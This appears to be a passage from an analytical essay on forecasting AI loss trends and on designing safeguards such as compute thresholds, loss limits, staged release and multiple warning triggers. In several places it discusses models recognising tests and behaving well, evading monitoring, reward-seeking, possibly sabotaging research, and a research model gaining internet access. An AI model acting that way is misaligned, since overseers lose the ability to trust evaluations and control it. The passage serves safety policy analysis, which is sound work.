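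A forecast should also state how much data it is based on. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back (τ = m), and beyond that point the error in the slope is larger. As a rough guide, nine months of data after a break support a forecast of about nine months. The fast slope's date of April 2027 is within that limit, but extrapolating the same slope to 2029 would exceed it.

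An error in the starting level is less serious, because it shifts every date by the same amount. The possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's time horizons equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift each date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts a date by less than two weeks after one doubling but by four months after ten.

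Forecasters can draw on several models and precedents, since none deserves all the weight. *Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) recommends making a first estimate from several groups of similar cases, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting it with knowledge of how the specific case works. For pretraining loss, the groups might be the 53 technologies, the chip industry's trends and earlier breaks in AI progress. The adjustment would consider causal arguments such as gw's, that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed pretraining.

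The adjustment matters because a trend with a strong record can end for reasons that its past values don't show. *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites how growth in serial processor speed broke down in 2004, and a commenter asked whether this was hindsight. It was not, because a forecaster who had asked how the threshold voltage could keep falling would have had good reason to doubt that the growth would continue.

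The post also quotes a criticism that a standard statistical method for weighting models allows for uncertainty about which model is right but assumes that exactly one is. The same criticism applies to the table of two slopes, because OpenAI's loss could keep falling quickly for a few months and then slow to roughly its average rate since 2022, about 0.05 a year. The next table adds that average rate as a third case, with two invented sets of weights.

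| Rate from November 2026 | Date of 0.70 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year | April 2027 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 a year | January 2028 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.022 a year | August 2029 | 20% | 20% |

A gives a 50% chance of reaching 0.70 by the end of 2027 and B gives 20%, but both give 80% by the end of 2028. Their disagreement about the break therefore matters a lot for plans that depend on reaching 0.70 by the end of 2027, though it hardly affects plans that run to 2029.

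The set of models should include breaks in both directions. Five of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared could accelerate or stay straight, but could not slow down. That was reasonable for a study of whether progress had sped up, but a forecaster who used the same list would leave out most of the ways progress could slow. The chip industry's history is biased the other way, because its well-known breaks were slowdowns. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had little data at those horizons.

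A break that speeds up progress moves the date less than one that slows it down. If OpenAI's fast slope doubled, its loss would reach 0.70 about two months earlier. If the slow slope halved, it would get there 2.7 years later. Most of the possible dates are therefore in the near future, with a long tail of later ones, so a symmetrical margin of error around one date would be wrong.

Finally, forecasters should write down in advance which observations would change their minds. The most useful are those that are much more likely under one competing model than another. A released model at 0.73 by the middle of 2027 would be a poor test, because OpenAI already has one almost that good and could release it under any of the three scenarios. A released model at 0.70 or below by 1 July 2027 would be a much better test. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether the fast slope continues,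 and gives this result an 80% chance if it does and 10% if it doesn't. If the model appears, the probability of the fast slope rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%.

The note should also specify the measurement in advance, including the test data and the tokenizer. Otherwise the forecaster can explain away an unwelcome result. The note should also state whose progress counts, because a break in the overall frontier may reflect only one company's models, as nostalgebraist argued for 2024.

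### Whether hedged forecasts are too vague to use

A forecast with several models, two directions and a range of dates can still be scored if it gives probabilities for dated events. Some hedged forecasts don't, and one like "progress may speed up or slow down" is compatible with every outcome and gives nobody a reason to act. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is worse than the average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 for someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time.

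Farmer and Lafond argue that planners need probabilities, and that single-valued forecasts can be dangerous when uncertainty is large. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. An investor can use that figure directly to account for a risk that a single predicted price would have left out.

The same applies to an organisation facing OpenAI's two slopes. Suppose it needs four months to build harder tests for a model at 0.70. Starting now would cost $1 million, which would be wasted if the model came years later. Being unprepared would cost $10 million. The organisation should start if the probability of the fast slope is above 10%, so a forecaster who puts that probability at 20% and one who puts it at 80% would both tell it to start. If a forecaster gave the fast slope a 40% chance but reported only the most likely date, August 2029,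 the organisation would wait.

Hedged forecasts don't settle every decision. If starting now cost $5 million, the threshold would be 50%, between the two forecasters' estimates. The organisation would have good reason to pay for better evidence, such as a plot of OpenAI's loss against training compute, or to look for a cheaper first step that doesn't depend on knowing which slope is right.

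## Safety plans that do not depend on one curve

Several laws and company policies use training compute to decide which AI models need extra precautions. This works only while a given amount of compute corresponds to roughly the same ability. When developers find better training methods, or improve a model further after pretraining, these rules start to cover different models from the ones their drafters intended.

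### Fixed compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

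Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods then cut the compute needed for it by two-thirds each year.

| Years later | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

The model falls below the American threshold after about eight months and below the European one after 2.7 years. At the slower rate of 1.9-fold a year that Patel and Han measured, these times are 13 months and 4.7 years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they would be less than four months and 1.3 years.

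By McCandlish's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are already below the American threshold. If that figure includes all the training that California counts, they are not frontier models under SB 53. A company that had trained even one model above the threshold would still be a frontier developer, but for models below it, the company would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model.

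The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses to answer. Ord roughly estimates that 1,000 times as much reasoning improves performance about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

If progress in methods stalled instead, the rules would cover too many models. On the MIT group's assumptions, 10²⁵ operations cost about $100 million, and falling hardware prices would cut that to about $19 million in five years. Many small developers could then exceed the European threshold with models no more dangerous than older ones.

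Lawmakers could lower a threshold automatically every year, but they would have to guess the rate. If they cut it to a third each year while efficiency improved only 1.9-fold a year, the threshold would be about ten times too low after five years. The EU and California rely on review instead. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose one. From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

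### Effective compute

Early company policies tried to solve this problem by counting effective compute instead of operations. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase.

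A developer can apply a fixed threshold without a scaling law, but measuring effective compute usually requires one. The developer has to estimate how much compute its old methods would have needed to match the new model, usually from a fitted curve. The drop in loss on OpenAI's code from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to a 5- to 100-fold increase in effective compute, depending on the lowest loss achievable, which is unknown. A rule that requires testing after every fourfold increase would therefore call for between one and three rounds of tests.

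A rule that triggered tests based only on loss would have triggered hardly any between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's ECI score rose by 27 points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly covered this gap by also calling for tests after every three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements, a schedule that does not depend on a scaling law.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed a different kind of threshold along with OpenAI's loss data. He suggests that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current methods of auditing alignment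 to get worse as models approach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and models to become more aware of being tested.

For this purpose, loss has a clear advantage over compute. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the operations, the model can fall below a compute threshold but still triggers a loss limit. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from efficiency.

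A limit on loss per token would treat companies unequally. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 200 nats in total. Another company's tokenizer splits the same passage into 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65 per token, or 208 nats in total. The second model predicts the passage slightly worse, but it is the only one that would break a rule against loss below 0.70 per token. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of text would largely fix the problem.

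### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports them in detail.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which helped o3 outscore GPT-4.5 even though o3 had a higher loss. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

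He also argues that developers could deliberately raise the measured loss while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the model gave each token containing a Z a probability of one in a billion, each of those tokens would add about 20.7 nats to the total loss. With one such token in every 500, the average loss would rise by about 0.04, which is two-thirds of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and 0.70.

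An auditor would notice that trick and could undo it with a little extra training. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a company that has a legitimate reason to switch to predicting several tokens at once. They think a limit would need either good faith or technically skilled auditors who can read the training code and inspect the data.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That is a reason to think a loss limit could make models less safe as well as less capable, and it is consistent with the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training. But the objection applies to a limit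 on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements".

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover ways AI can become more able that loss does not measure. They are harder to measure than loss, partly because a model may recognise when it is being tested for evasion.

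Measuring how much AI speeds up research is difficult even with good access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. It also sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. However, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so the public could read the conclusions but not check much of the reasoning behind them.

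### How much time a loss limit would buy

If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models holds at the frontier, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. A gain in ability that would otherwise take 12 months would take about 23, with a range of 16 to 34, so a safety team that needed an extra year would probably get slightly less than that.

"At most" is too strong if better base models also help reinforcement learning, since post-training might then slow down too. If companies moved their best researchers and most of their compute into post-training, the delay from the cap would be shorter. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the cap.

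A cap on loss also lets unused improvements accumulate. Suppose the cap lasts two years, and each year algorithms improve 2.8-fold and available compute grows 3.55-fold. When the cap ends, a developer can train with about 99 times as much effective compute as before. Under the 2024 refit of the loss formula, this would cut the avoidable loss by 56% in one step. The algorithmic improvements alone would cut it by 31%. A safety plan that includes a cap would therefore need to prepare for the sudden improvement that the cap helps create.

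Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that the extra time is worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm, and that a flawed first standard could be amended. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is less convinced. He would rather cap the compute used for research, partly because another country could steal the accumulated algorithms. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

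### How safeguards fail when a curve breaks

The table compares seven designs. The nine-month lag comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that companies limit the AI models they use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

| Safeguard | Progress speeds up | Progress slows down | A measure stops tracking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
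| Fixed compute threshold | Better methods carry dangerous models under it | Covers many harmless models | Misses longer reasoning |
| Loss limit | Binds sooner | May never bind | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Tests at set intervals | More change between tests | Unneeded tests | Repeats the same mistake |
| Safety margin | Runs out sooner | Restricts models too early | Gives false reassurance |
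| Several triggers | Works if one of them keeps up | More false alarms | Works if the others use different evidence |
| Approval at each stage | Reviewers fall behind | Little cost | Limited use may reveal the failure |
| Nine-month lag | Tightens automatically | Loosens automatically | Mostly unaffected |

If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. If the doubling time falls to two months, it grows eightfold. A developer can reduce the risk of missing such growth by testing after a fixed time or a fixed increase in effective compute, whichever comes first. The time limit ensures a test even if the scaling law fails, and the compute limit ensures an earlier one if scale jumps suddenly.

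Testing more often doesn't help if the tests are too easy. Developers often justify releasing a model by showing that its abilities fall below some level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers are running out of tests that can show this. Once a model passes every test, those tests can't set an upper limit on what it can do. Kinniment and colleagues have found the same problem with abilities relevant to AI research.

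**Safety margins.** A developer can begin preparing before a model reaches a limit. The margin has to cover the time needed to prepare:

margin = fastest plausible rate of change × preparation time

If preparation takes four months and loss falls at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.156 a year, the margin is 0.052, so preparation for a limit of 0.70 should start at 0.752. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, has already passed that point. But if loss falls at the old rate of 0.022 a year, crossing the same margin takes 2.4 years. Stopping development at 0.752 would then sacrifice years of progress, while starting to build better tests would take little effort. A wide margin is therefore much better suited to starting easy preparations than to halting development.

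Suppose a developer has three warning systems, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and raises false alarms about 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combined miss and false-alarm rates depend on how many systems must fire before the developer acts.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One system only | 20% | 10% |
| Act if any of the three fires | 0.8% | 27% |
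| Act if at least two fire | 10% | 2.8% |

The second rule's 0.8% miss rate depends heavily on the assumption that the tests fail independently. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model recognises all three tests and behaves well in each, the rule misses almost 11% of dangerous models. Three behavioural tests are therefore weaker protection than a mixture of evidence, such as training compute, loss, ability after training and incidents in real use. ECI and METR's time horizon are only partly independent, because both rely heavily on programming tasks.

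Developers can tie safeguards to the abilities a model shows in tests, without any forecast. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes policies in which developers specify dangerous abilities in advance and connect test results to decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Nobody had to know how much compute or what loss would produce that ability. But this approach only covers abilities that someone has thought of, and Pachocki expects new abilities that developers may not be testing for today.

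OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and external release. Developers keep the model in isolated environments during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely when staff begin using it, and add protections against misuse before release. The model must pass a review before each move to the next stage.

Releasing a model in stages protects against surprises because each stage produces evidence about the actual model before more people can use it. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has only a 5% chance of showing it, but 20,000 tasks done by staff have an 86% chance. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access,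 built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and restored limited access.

Staff don't use a model in every way that attackers would, so a clean record inside the company is only partial evidence of safety. A model can also do harm before its first approval. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation would address Kaplan's concern more directly than a limit on loss, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

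A rule that AI researchers must use models at least nine months old adjusts to the pace of progress. If ECI rises by 16 points a year, researchers have to use models 12 points behind the newest. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to 24 points, and if progress stops, the rule hardly holds researchers back. The rule also makes it harder for a new model to sabotage research or influence the training of its successor. But auditors have to decide what counts as AI research, and the rule would have to specify whether further training makes an old model count as new.

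### What hedging costs

A developer that releases four harmless models a year and acts whenever any of the three warning systems fires can expect about one false alarm a year, compared with one every two and a half years for a single system. If each alarm delays a release by a month, the developer is at a substantial disadvantage in a competitive market. Delay can also reduce safety if a less careful rival moves ahead. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the models available to copy would be less capable, but it still allows for that competition when it sets a tolerable level of risk.

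A graduated response would reduce the delay to harmless models. One trigger could lead to two weeks of extra tests, and two triggers could stop the release. Based on the figures in the table, 27% of harmless models would then face the two-week delay, and only 2.8% would have their release stopped. Dangerous models that set off just one trigger would at least get the extra tests.

Good tests are also expensive. To measure whether a model helps with biological attacks, for example, a developer can recruit novices to carry out a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. The Frontier Model Forum describes such tests as a more direct way to estimate risk, but no developer could run one at every small increase in compute.

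In principle, the most accurate safeguard would limit risk itself. AI Futures Project suggests that several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Three companies at that level for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The approach rewards precautions as well as slower development, and it does not need a scaling law. But it depends on subjective estimates, companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

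### The case for simple thresholds

A compute threshold avoids most of those problems. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and an auditor can check the total from hardware records without judging how dangerous the model is. The same number applies to every company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply similar reasoning to limits on research compute. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work. They accept that such a definition will sometimes count harmless work as capabilities research, because they think missing work that speeds up AI would be worse.

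AI Futures Project recommends starting with simple rules and moving to more demanding ones as the government learns to measure AI ability and risk. Its first option is to halt improvements temporarily, possibly by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The next option would reserve about 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. These shares are easier to audit than a risk estimate, but their effect still depends on how productive research is. If better methods made each unit of research compute three times as productive, the remaining 5% would achieve as much as 15% does now. The plan therefore includes regular measurements of ability so that the government can adjust the shares.

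The same approach would improve existing laws. A fixed compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers must open their records and submit to tests, and it works reasonably well even when the relationship between compute and ability drifts, but it is a poor way to certify that models below the threshold are safe. A law could cover a developer's smaller models once that developer has trained one above the threshold, and could separately cover any model that reaches a specified level of ability. A threefold gain in efficiency would then not be enough to exempt a leading company's next model from the tests.
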